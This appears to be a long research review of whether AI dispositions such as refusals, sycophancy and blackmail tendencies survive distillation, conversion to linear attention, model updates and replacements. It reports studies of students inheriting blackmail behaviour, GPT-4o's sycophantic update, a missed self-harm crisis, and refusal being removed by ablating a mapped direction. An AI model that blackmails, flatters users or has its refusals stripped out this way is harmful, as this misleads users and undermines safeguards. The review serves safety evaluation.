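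Tang and Yen's table has some evidence about a disposition they didn't plant. The unmodified Qwen3-32B teacher was more harm-avoiding than any of the three students, and all three moved towards it, by 10 to 21 points. The unmodified Mistral teacher was also more harm-avoiding than all three students, but only one, Granite, moved towards it. Learning to reason step by step could also have changed the students' answers, regardless of the teacher's disposition.

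Better evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, which studied traits that had arisen in Gemini models on their own. Two of these were doubting that the year is really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 general prompts. The student acquired both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but mostly didn't when other companies' models wrote them. A third trait, expressing distress when repeatedly told it is wrong, hardly depended on which model wrote the answers.

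Removing the prompts whose answers mentioned a date, about 7% of the total, made almost no difference to the student's doubt about the year. The doubt went away when the team kept those prompts but used another model's answers. Google DeepMind thinks subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, because the two Gemini models have different starting weights and the students sometimes scored higher than the teacher and sometimes lower.

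*Open distillation of hereditary traits* repeated the experiment with public models from different families, and the results depended heavily on which teacher and student were paired. The blackmail rate of a Nemotron student rose from about 5% to 26% after it learned from a Gemma teacher, but that of a Qwen student with the same teacher stayed at 0–1%. A Llama student of a Qwen teacher denied about 35% of documented facts that the Chinese government disputes or suppresses, up from 1%, even though a filter flagged only 4 of the 20,000 training examples as being about such subjects.

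The student may also acquire a disposition that differs from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes developed a preference for something similar to the teacher's favourite instead of the favourite itself. A student that should have learned to question changed bank details might instead become wary of invoices in general. Some teams distil repeatedly, using each student as the next teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through ten generations and found a large drop at the first step and a slow decline afterwards, so a check after the first distillation would detect most of the loss.

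A developer who wants to keep a disposition can't confirm that it is in the training data by reading the data, just as Cloud and colleagues couldn't find the preference for owls in theirs. Small changes to the data can also remove the disposition. In the open replication, deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play left the Nemotron student's blackmail rate at 26%, but giving those prompts answers from a different model cut it to 9%. That change weakened a bad disposition, but a team that replaces a few hundred of the teacher's answers with better-written ones from another model could lose a good one in the same way.

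## Transformers converted to linear attention

Several converted models have nearly matched their originals on standard tests while losing the ability to answer exam questions, solve maths problems in writing or find a sentence in a long document. These losses occurred even though a converted model starts with most of the original network, including its vocabulary, MLP layers and often some of its attention layers. One might therefore expect it to keep more of the original's dispositions than a student trained only on the original's answers.

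### How linear attention works

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. The key works like a label, the value is the information filed under it, and the query is a search term. Ordinary attention, known as softmax attention, compares the current query with every key so far and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{i\le t} w_i\,v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\le t} e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

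Here $s_i$ scores how well key $i$ matches the query, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The exponential gives close matches most of the weight. If one key scores 5 higher than another, its value gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight. The layer can therefore pick a single account number out of a long document, but it has to store the key and value of every token in a cache that grows with the text.

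Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product $\phi(q)^{\top}\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is some simple function. Leaving out the normalization, the sum can then be rearranged:

$$o_t = \sum_{i\le t} v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}\phi(q_t) = S_t\,\phi(q_t), \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}$$

The matrix $S_t$ is the layer's state. The layer adds each token to the state and can then discard that token's key and value, so the memory it needs never grows. With vectors of 128 numbers, the state contains 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. After 32,768 tokens, the cache for softmax attention would be 512 times as large as this state.

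Exact recall suffers because everything shares this small space. Suppose all keys have length 1, and ignore $\phi$. Searching the state for $k_1$ returns

$$S_t k_1 = v_1 + \sum_{j\neq 1} (k_j^{\top}k_1)\,v_j,$$

which equals $v_1$ if every other key is perpendicular to $k_1$. A space with 128 dimensions has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular keys. In a longer text some keys must overlap, and their values blur together.

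Newer kinds of linear attention reduce the blurring by erasing as well as adding. Gated DeltaNet uses the rule

$$S_t = S' + \beta_t\,(v_t - S'k_t)\,k_t^{\top}, \qquad S' = \alpha_t S_{t-1},$$

where $\alpha_t$ makes old contents fade and $\beta_t$ controls how far the new value replaces whatever the state held under the same key. If both equal 1, searching for $k_t$ straight afterwards returns exactly $v_t$. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) works similarly but has a separate fading rate for each dimension of the key.

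Erasing could make it harder for the model to flag changed bank details, because it has to compare the new account number with the old one. If both numbers have the same key, the new one overwrites the old. Most recent conversions therefore produce hybrids, which keep softmax attention in about a quarter of their layers, and those layers can still look up the old number.

Even short tests can show the difference. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and in about 80% of passages that word also appears earlier. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) attributes its converted model's shortfall on this test to linear attention's weakness at recalling earlier words.

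### Layer matching, distillation and further training

Most conversions, including the one by Chen and colleagues, begin by matching each new layer to the one it replaces. In *When Perplexity Lies*, Kostelec, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 60 million tokens for this stage when they converted Qwen3-0.6B, a small public model with 28 layers. Their best hybrid had KDA in 21 layers and softmax attention in the other 7.

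Small errors in the separate layers build up once the layers run together, so the next step is to distill the whole model end to end. Kostelec and colleagues used forward KL, first on 500 million tokens of web text and then on instructions with answers written by Qwen3 models. Some teams then use ordinary fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning.

Developers who convert a model also have to decide which layers keep softmax attention, and a poorly chosen measurement can fail to show what a layer does. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to gpt-oss Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA made a related conversion of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, restricting 8 of its 18 full attention layers to the most recent 8,192 tokens. Their usual method swaps one layer at a time and measures how much the activations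 used for next-token prediction change. They realized that this would miss damage to long-range connections, because most tokens depend mainly on nearby text, so they scored each swap on a benchmark of reasoning about long documents.

### A model that kept answering "A"

Bao (2026), in *Stuck on "A"*, converted the base version of Qwen3-0.6B on a single rented graphics card by replacing 21 of its 28 attention layers with KDA, then asked what the conversion had broken.

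After layer matching, the model's average loss on ordinary text fell from 9.48 to 4.13, but it answered only 25.5% of questions correctly on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. End-to-end distillation on 57 million tokens then reduced the loss to 2.94, close to the original model's 2.81. This difference means that the converted model typically gave the actual next token about 12% less probability than the original did. However, it still scored only 28.8% on C-Eval, compared with 50.6% for the original.

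The low score could mean that the model had lost the answers, or that it had retained them but could no longer pick the right letter. To tell these apart, Bao made 161 new questions from the training text and asked each one four times, moving every option along one place each time so that the correct answer appeared once under each letter. A model that has retained the answer should get all four right, while one that always picks the same letter gets exactly one right, whether or not it has retained the answer.

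| | Original | Converted | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval accuracy | 50.6% | 28.8% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy in the rotation test | 66.5% | 36.2% | 53.7% |
| Share of answers that were "A" | not reported | 81.1% | 58.5% |
| Questions with the same letter all four times | not reported | 106 of 161 | 47 of 161 |
| Average margin of the correct letter | +0.995 | −0.117 | +0.233 |

The margin is the log-probability of the correct letter minus that of the most likely wrong one. After conversion, the model answered "A" 81% of the time and gave the same letter in all four orders on two-thirds of the questions.

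Bao doesn't report how often the original model answered "A", so the original model may already have had this habit. But it got 428 of the 644 trials right, and "A" was correct in only 161, so at least 267 of its answers were other letters. It therefore answered "A" at most 58.5% of the time, which means the conversion raised the share by at least 22 points.

Bao calls this an "interface injury", meaning that the model had lost the connection between an answer's content and its letter. The web text used for distillation gives little practice at multiple-choice questions, so a student can match the original closely on that text without keeping the connection. Much of the knowledge seems to have survived. On the 55 questions where the model changed its letter, it got 127 of 220 trials right, or 58%. These may have been the easier questions, but a model that had forgotten everything would have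 done much worse.

The repair took 1,000 training steps. Bao selected 6,250 other questions that the original model answered correctly in all four orders, and included every order in the training data so that each letter was correct equally often. Another 6,000 examples covered poetry and translation. The converted model was trained to match the original's probabilities on the answers only. Its C-Eval score rose by 12.5 points, but it matched the original somewhat less closely on ordinary text (KL divergence rose from 0.160 to 0.196).

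Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. In a separate experiment, Bao continued the ordinary distillation from the same checkpoint for 1,000 steps, and the C-Eval score reached only 28.7% or 30.5%, depending on a temperature setting. The repair questions did not overlap with C-Eval, so training on them probably restored access to knowledge instead of teaching the answers. Some knowledge may still be gone, since the repaired model remained 9 points below the original and Bao never tested whether it could recognize correct answers without using letters. Bao also used the same C-Eval questions to choose between checkpoints, which could have slightly inflated the later scores.

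This kind of damage could mislead a safety evaluation. WMDP, the benchmark of dangerous knowledge used in the unlearning studies, also consists of multiple-choice questions. A converted model that always answered "A" would score about 25% and appear to know nothing dangerous, yet it might explain the same material in response to open-ended questions. A little fine-tuning on harmless exam questions could raise its score again.

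### A persona added after the conversion

Bao also claims that "persona alignment survives conversion", but the experiment did not test this. The original was a base model without the persona, an assistant called Qingyi. Bao trained the persona in after converting and repairing the model, using 7,768 steps of fine-tuning, 300 steps on questions about its identity and 100 steps of preference training.

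C-Eval accuracy hardly changed during this training, rising from 41.3% to 41.8%. The experiment shows that a converted model can learn a persona without losing its exam performance. Testing whether a persona survives conversion would require training it into the original model, converting that model, and checking for the persona before any further persona training.

A software error can easily make such a check go wrong, as happened in this project. At first, Bao's new layers did not use the stored state while the model was generating text, so its output was nonsense from the second token on. Because of this bug, the persona seemed not to have taken hold in several tests. It reappeared once Bao fixed the code, without retraining.

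### When the linear part does nothing

A conversion can also score well because the model has found a way around its new parts. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, studied LoLCATs, a well-known method that puts two kinds of attention into each converted layer. In their version, softmax attention covers a sliding window of the latest 64 tokens, and linear attention covers everything before that. They switched off one part at a time by setting its output to zero, then ran six common benchmarks. These are the average scores for Mistral-7B:

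| Active parts | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3 |
| Window and linear attention | 65.5 |
| Window only | 65.6 |
| Linear attention only | 34.8 |
| No attention at all | 34.4 |

Guessing would score about 33%. The converted model kept 96% of the original's performance, but removing the linear attention made no difference, and using it alone was barely better than having no attention. The publicly released LoLCATs weights for Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result. Llama-3-8B was a partial exception, losing 1.5 points on average without its linear attention.

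Benfeghoul and colleagues trace the problem to layer matching. LoLCATs trains the linear part and the window together to reproduce the original layer's output, and the window can reproduce most of it by itself. Before fine-tuning, Mistral's linear part scored 47.2% without the window when it had been trained alone to reproduce the output, compared with 35.4% after joint training. One remedy they propose is to switch the window off at random during training so that the model can't rely on it.

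Common benchmark questions are short, so a model can do well on them using mainly nearby text. In a long conversation, a rule given at the start, such as never giving out customers' addresses, would eventually fall outside the window. Some information can still travel further by passing from layer to layer, but a model with idle linear attention might follow the rule perfectly in a short test and break it late in a long conversation. Nobody has reported this failure, though it follows fairly directly from what the switched-off components did.

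### Likelihood scores and written answers

Researchers can score a model's answer to a multiple-choice question in two ways. With likelihood scoring, they compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers and count the most probable answer as its choice. With generation, the model writes an answer, and software checks it.

Kostelec and colleagues applied the second method to QRWKV6-7B-Instruct, which another team had converted from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by replacing all of its attention. They compared the results with the likelihood scores that its developers had published:

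| Benchmark | Likelihood: original | Likelihood: converted | Written: original | Written: converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.5 | 81.4 | 91.9 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.0 | 56.3 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.5 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
| WinoGrande | 71.4 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 57.5 |

The average gap between the models was 0.2 points under likelihood scoring and 20.8 points for written answers. The gap was larger on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the score fell from 90.2% to 17.4%. Part of the difference may come from answers in the wrong format, since the software has to find each answer in the text. Wrong formatting would still be a fault for users, and it can't easily explain such large losses in maths.

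Likelihood scoring can reveal damage, as it did when Bao used it and found the "A" habit. But in Kostelec and colleagues' conversions, it often favoured the wrong training method. They compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 million tokens, counting only the answers in the loss. On HellaSwag, the fine-tuned model scored 1.1 points higher than the distilled one under likelihood scoring, but 10.2 points lower when the models had to write their answers. Keeping the remaining softmax layers frozen during the last stage improved written answers by an average of 5.2 points but likelihood scores by only 0.4.

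A test that only compares the probabilities of a prepared refusal and a prepared harmful answer could miss a converted model that starts by refusing but ends up helping. Testers need to read full answers that the model generates itself.

### Long texts lost and partly recovered

Still more damage appears on longer texts. Chen and colleagues wrote that earlier converted models performed poorly on long contexts. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (*On-Policy Attention Linearization*, 2026) tested several public conversions, including Chen and colleagues' HypeNet models, on finding facts planted in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They also averaged the models' scores on a set of maths benchmarks.

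| Converted model | Finding facts (%), original → converted | Maths (%), original → converted |
|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | 100.0 → 0.1 | 49.0 → 10.6 |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | 99.8 → 67.9 | 36.0 → 21.6 |
| HypeNet-5B | 99.9 → 58.0 | 58.5 → 6.4 |
| OPAL-Qwen3 | 99.9 → 100.0 | 81.1 → 67.6 |
| OPAL-MiMo | 97.0 → 97.7 | 77.3 → 72.2 |

QRWKV6-7B, which had come within 0.2 points of its original model under likelihood scoring, retrieved almost nothing. HypeNet-5B scored 88–96% at retrieving a single planted fact, but only 28–37% when the text also contained similar facts as distractors.

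Raje and colleagues produced the last two models in the table with their method, OPAL. They replaced three-quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet and did the usual matching and distillation on 1 billion tokens. Then they added 2 billion tokens of on-policy distillation. They argue that recurrent models especially need on-policy distillation, because a mistake in the model's text also enters its state and affects every later token. At first the model wrote 512 tokens at a time. Whenever its match to the original stopped improving, they doubled the length, up to 32,000 tokens.

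A comparison supports their explanation. They continued training copies of the same partly trained Qwen3 model for 400 million tokens, using either on-policy distillation or fixed text. The on-policy model solved 33.3% of problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. The models trained on fixed text solved about 17%, whether that text came from a dataset or from the original model.

The perfect retrieval score is limited evidence of general recovery, because Raje and colleagues trained the model on artificial retrieval tasks much like the ones they tested. The model recovered other abilities less fully, reaching 83% of the original's maths average and 87% of its performance on common-sense questions. For MiMo, these figures were 93% and 94%.

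The method trains the converted model on text it generates itself, including text that follows its own mistakes, which is an advantage for preserving implicit behaviours. But it uses reverse KL, which can let the model lose an occasional habit such as adding a warning, and its training prompts cover only maths, general instructions and retrieval.

### Does refusal survive?

No published study seems to have measured refusals, or any other safety disposition, before and after a transformer's conversion to linear attention, although an appendix could contain such a result. Bao lists unstable refusal behaviour among the final model's limitations but gives no refusal rate. The conversion probably didn't cause this instability, since the original was a base model and the assistant training came after the conversion.

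NVIDIA has released *gpt-oss-puzzle-88B*, which Bercovich and colleagues converted from gpt-oss-120B, and its model card describes it as ready for commercial use. The card lists eight benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, maths, code, following instructions and long documents, but no refusal test. It refers readers to separate notes on safety. The distillation prompts came from a collection that includes safety prompts, which may have helped preserve refusals. The reinforcement learning afterwards covered maths, coding, knowledge questions and following instructions, and the card lists no safety dataset for it.

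Research on unconverted models gives some reason for optimism. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared transformers such as Llama-3.1-8B with Falcon-Mamba-7B, a recurrent model without attention. They found a rotation that aligned the two models' activations on the same prompts. A detector trained to recognize harmful prompts in Llama then also worked in Falcon-Mamba. When they mapped Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba and removed it there, the model answered harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Removing a random direction had much less effect.

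A model without attention can therefore represent refusal in much the same way as a transformer. But different companies trained these models separately, so the result doesn't show whether refusal survives when someone replaces a transformer's attention. Bosco and Srinivasan could control refusals with a direction measured in each layer's new output, but not with one measured in the running total to which the network adds that output. A developer checking a converted model who looked only at the running total might wrongly conclude that the conversion had destroyed the refusal direction.

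*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) points to the same conclusion. By moving groups of weights between safety-trained models and their counterparts without that training, it located refusal mainly in the MLP layers, which architecture conversions copy. However, Bao, Kostelec and colleagues, and Raje and colleagues all retrained the MLP layers during end-to-end distillation, mostly on text with no harmful requests. In Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, chat models distilled on harmless instructions lost many of their refusals. A converted model might lose them the same way, even if its new attention layers were perfect.

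*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) tested seven techniques that approximate a network's internal values to save computation, and found consistent losses of safety across ten models. Linear attention is a different kind of approximation, so this result is only a reason to check whether converted models also become less safe.

*Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares Ring-mini-linear-2.0, a converted hybrid, with a version of the same base model that kept its full attention. In 11 of 13 languages, activations for a sentence and its English translation were less similar in the hybrid than in the full-attention model. If refusals learned in English reach other languages through shared representations, they might transfer less well in such a hybrid. This is speculative, because the difference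 may come from the models' separate training after the conversion, and Bandarkar and colleagues don't claim that the lower similarity is harmful.

A first test would need no new training, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and QRWKV6-7B-Instruct are both public. Researchers could give both models the same harmful and harmless requests, let them write full answers, and repeat the test with the request or a relevant rule at different distances back in a long text. They would need to count incoherent answers separately from refusals, because a model that solves only 17% of school maths problems may fail to help with a harmful request without refusing it.

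## GPT-4o's 2025 update and replacement

Most of the models in the experiments described so far were small, and few people depended on them. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That month, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree, and withdrew the update within days. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and some users protested until OpenAI brought the older model back.

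The update and the move to GPT-5 show how a large developer decides that a replacement is good enough, and how a change can pass its tests and still be obvious to users. They don't isolate the effect of rounding or a new attention layer on a disposition, because the update came from further training and GPT-5 was a new model.

### What went wrong in the April update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

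1. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday.
2. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.
3. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to limit the harm.
4. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

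The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had described the update to users as "subtle changes" that would make GPT-4o more proactive.

OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, during which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

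OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial, but such changes can still favour flattery when combined. Suppose a frank answer earns 0.2 points more reward than a flattering one, and each of two changes narrows this gap by 0.12. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.08, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, so training starts to favour it. It is uncertain whether this happened, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

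### Why the tests did not stop the release

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None |

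OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged flattery, so avoiding sycophancy was not strictly an implicit behaviour. Staff had also discussed the risk for some time, but nobody had turned the rule into a release test.

The A/B test was also a poor independent check because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test even if its answers were bad.

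OpenAI weighed these results against the impressions of a few testers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight. Testers may also feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens.

Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned optional early trials for some updates, and promised to announce even small changes along with their known limitations. Problems still reached users. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The update was only supposed to improve the length of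 responses.

### The replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Most users immediately lost access to GPT-4o, but OpenAI restored it as an option within days, after protests under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying customers had needed more time to switch models for tasks such as coming up with creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

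In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 13% described practical dependence on GPT-4o, and 27% an emotional attachment to it. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business. Another had named the model Rui and felt that Rui could not exist on GPT-5.

Some of the anger was about having no choice. Of the posts that explicitly complained about losing the choice, 31% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. People might object to a forced change even if the new model behaved much like the old one, so the size of a protest is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and they can't show how many of ChatGPT's users agreed.

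GPT-4o's manner was mostly implicit. OpenAI had advertised parts of it, and its March 2025 release notes described the model as more intuitive, creative and collaborative. But OpenAI's accounts of the replacement don't mention requiring GPT-5 to keep this manner or testing whether it did. People had come to depend on GPT-4o's manner anyway, as Hyrum's law predicts.

In September 2025 OpenAI expanded the Model Spec's guidance on default personality. In October it added a section that discourages emotional reliance on the model, and created a set of test prompts for emotional reliance. The model was now explicitly meant to avoid a behaviour that some users treasured, and OpenAI had a way to test for it. OpenAI says the demand for warmth also shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users can now adjust how warm the model sounds.

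After GPT-4o returned, users who selected it did not always get it. Wu recounts that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, regardless of the user's choice. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its emotional support could therefore get another model's answers in those conversations. The change to the surrounding system altered the behaviour users saw, even though GPT-4o's weights stayed the same.

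OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and fans reacted similarly, calling its replacement inferior (Blake, 2026).

### Did users miss warmth or flattery?

Some of what users missed may have been the sycophancy that OpenAI wanted to remove. OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among GPT-5's advances, and in its early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with GPT-4o. The baseline was the version of GPT-4o in use after OpenAI withdrew the April update, so even the restored version flattered people more than GPT-5 did. A perfectly faithful copy of GPT-4o would have preserved this sycophancy.

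VentureBeat reported a stronger form of this view from one critic, who argued that GPT-4o mirrored people's emotions and reinforced their delusions in ways that looked like care, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. The critic could be right about GPT-4o's behaviour, but the campaign is weak evidence for it, because people would also campaign to keep a model that had given them good help. Someone who relied on GPT-4o for business ideas, for example, may have lost something useful that had nothing to do with flattery.

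In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tried to measure the difference. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations of ten turns each, ran each one five times on three OpenAI models, and had a language model score the replies out of 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
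| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores did not differ significantly, but the other two scores did, in opposite directions. GPT-4o also had a serious failure that the averages don't show. When a 17-year-old described harming themselves, its score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. A user who felt understood by GPT-4o might not have noticed this failure.

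The study doesn't show that users imagined the loss of warmth. All three models had a median empathy score of 9, which leaves little room to detect a difference, and a clinical rating of empathy may not capture what people liked about GPT-4o's style. The scores came from a product made by the first author's company, and no human checked them. The study also didn't test GPT-4o's direct successor, which OpenAI lists as gpt-5-main.

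Still, the results are a good reason to judge each behaviour separately. A developer might want to keep GPT-4o's caution about advice and its help with creative work, but not its flattery or its failure to recognize a crisis.

### Claude models that kept, dropped and kept tests

*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (Jacopin, 2026) provides a smaller example that is easier to measure. Python programmers can put short tests, called doctests, inside the written description of a piece of code. Jacopin gave several models a prompt with 64 doctests and had them write the code for a priority queue, which keeps items in order of importance. Jacopin then counted how many of the tests remained in the finished file.

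| Claude model | Doctests kept |
|---|---|
| Haiku 3 | 100% |
| Haiku 3.5 | 0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% |

A comparison of only Haiku 3 and Haiku 4.5 would show no change, even though the behaviour was missing in every test of the version between them. Behaviour can disappear in one replacement and return in the next, so a developer needs to check each step.

The larger Opus models behaved similarly in Rust, another programming language. Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 left out all 28 tests in the prompt, while Opus 4.6 kept them all. The code from the older versions worked, so a benchmark that checked only whether the code was correct would have missed the omission. A company's automatic checks might also miss it, because there would be no tests in the file to fail.

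Jacopin suggests that the older Opus models treated the tests as a description of what the code should do rather than as text to copy. That is a reasonable reading of such a prompt, but the missing tests would still surprise a team that relied on them. The habit was also limited, since Opus 4.5 kept all 26 tests in a related Python experiment. These results come from one programming task with the models' randomness set to zero, and the three older Opus models had only one run each in Rust. The models were also new generations of Claude with different training, so nobody can attribute the changes to a particular cause.

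### Keeping the original for later comparison

OpenAI could undo the April update in about a day because it still had the previous version. Researchers can also learn from comparing older models with newer ones. This is one reason Anthropic promised, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of any model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also cited users' attachment to particular models, the risk that a model might misbehave to avoid replacement, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

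Storing weights costs little, but running old models for the public is expensive, and the cost grows with each one, so Anthropic still retires models. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models. Outside researchers usually have to finish their comparisons before a model is retired, and Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises ordinary users to do the same. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights also depends on the company's survival. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closed.

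GPT-4o shows what outsiders lose without such access. OpenAI changed the model repeatedly, but the newest dated snapshot it offered developers was from November 2024, according to Wu. In February 2026, it withdrew the later version, which was the closest to what ChatGPT users had known. OpenAI is due to withdraw the remaining versions on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI, 2026) reports that one campaigner has asked OpenAI to publish the weights as an archive, without the training data or methods.

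Suppose in 2028 a company's model pays an invoice without flagging the supplier's new bank details, and the developer wants to know whether the model it replaced in 2026 would have done the same. If nobody tested for this in 2026, old benchmark scores won't help. With the old weights, the developer can give both models the same invoices and compare the results. It would also need the old system prompt, settings and any rules for switching between models, since the weights alone would not reproduce what users had. The developer could also audit the old model with automated tools that did not exist when that model was released.

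## Finding behaviour changes nobody thought to test

In the invoice example, the developer knows what to ask the two models because a payment has already gone wrong. Before a release, developers have no such clue, but they still have to choose the inputs and decide which differences count, and either choice can lead them to miss the disposition that changed. They can reuse old tests, have a language model write new ones, replay real requests, or compare the models' activations.

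### Negative flips and reworded inputs

A regression suite is a fixed set of cases that engineers rerun on every new version. They usually summarize the results as accuracy, which can hide negative flips, the cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. With $N_-$ negative flips and $N_+$ repaired cases among $n$,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{n}, \qquad \text{negative flip rate} = \frac{N_-}{n}.$$

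If a converted model corrects 45 of the original model's errors on 1,000 invoice decisions but gets 40 wrong that the original got right, its accuracy still rises by half a percentage point.

As with churn, some flips are just noise, which null builds like Kaya's can measure. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that one model's answers to 8% of its questions changed between right and wrong across identical reruns without random sampling.

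The test software can cause flips too. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, tested Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 on 506 pairs of clips, with one physically possible event and one impossible event in each pair. They ran every pair under four settings. When they changed only which of the model's predictions the scoring code counted, the outcome changed for 214 pairs. The number of correct majority verdicts fell from 228 to 226, but accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1% because more pairs ended in a tie and were excluded. After any change to the test software, engineers should rerun the original model instead of relying on its stored scores.

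Counting negative flips requires a right answer for every case. Relation tests, which engineers call metamorphic tests, instead compare a model's answers to related inputs. If a model stops to ask about changed bank details, it should also stop when the supplier's name is in capitals or the email has a typo. Bao's test, which reordered the options of a multiple-choice question, was a relation test. In other relation tests, the answer should change. For example, adding "not" to a film review should usually reverse its rating.

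Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, turned this idea into a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, models that put a label on a piece of text:

1. The tool rewrites labelled examples according to ten relations, rejects invalid rewrites and stores the rest as a fixed test set.
2. It runs the old and new versions on each original and its rewrite.
3. It keeps only the examples whose original text both versions labelled correctly, so ordinary mistakes don't affect the comparison.
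4. It raises a flag if the share of pairs that satisfy a relation has dropped by more than a set threshold.

One study used a tool to check a classifier for behaviour changes through retraining, distillation and then quantization to eight bits. In 81 comparisons, the tool raised 16 flags, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Distillation accounted for the most flags (at least 8) and quantization for one. All 16 involved extra spaces, changed capitals or typing errors, and none involved relations that depend on meaning, such as negation.

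The result for quantization fits Kaya's finding that eight-bit builds behave almost like their originals, but we can infer little from it about four-bit builds. The paper tested only one classifier of each kind, all from the BERT family, which is much older and smaller than current chat models. A flag can also have a harmless cause. In the paper's main example, retraining raised accuracy on a three-label task from 46% to 73%, while the share of pairs unaffected by extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. A classifier that gave every text the same label would pass that test perfectly, so a weak model may look stable partly because it makes little use of the text.

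Relation tests can reveal a change that nobody predicted, but only if it affects a relation that somebody chose.

### Auditors that invent their own scenarios

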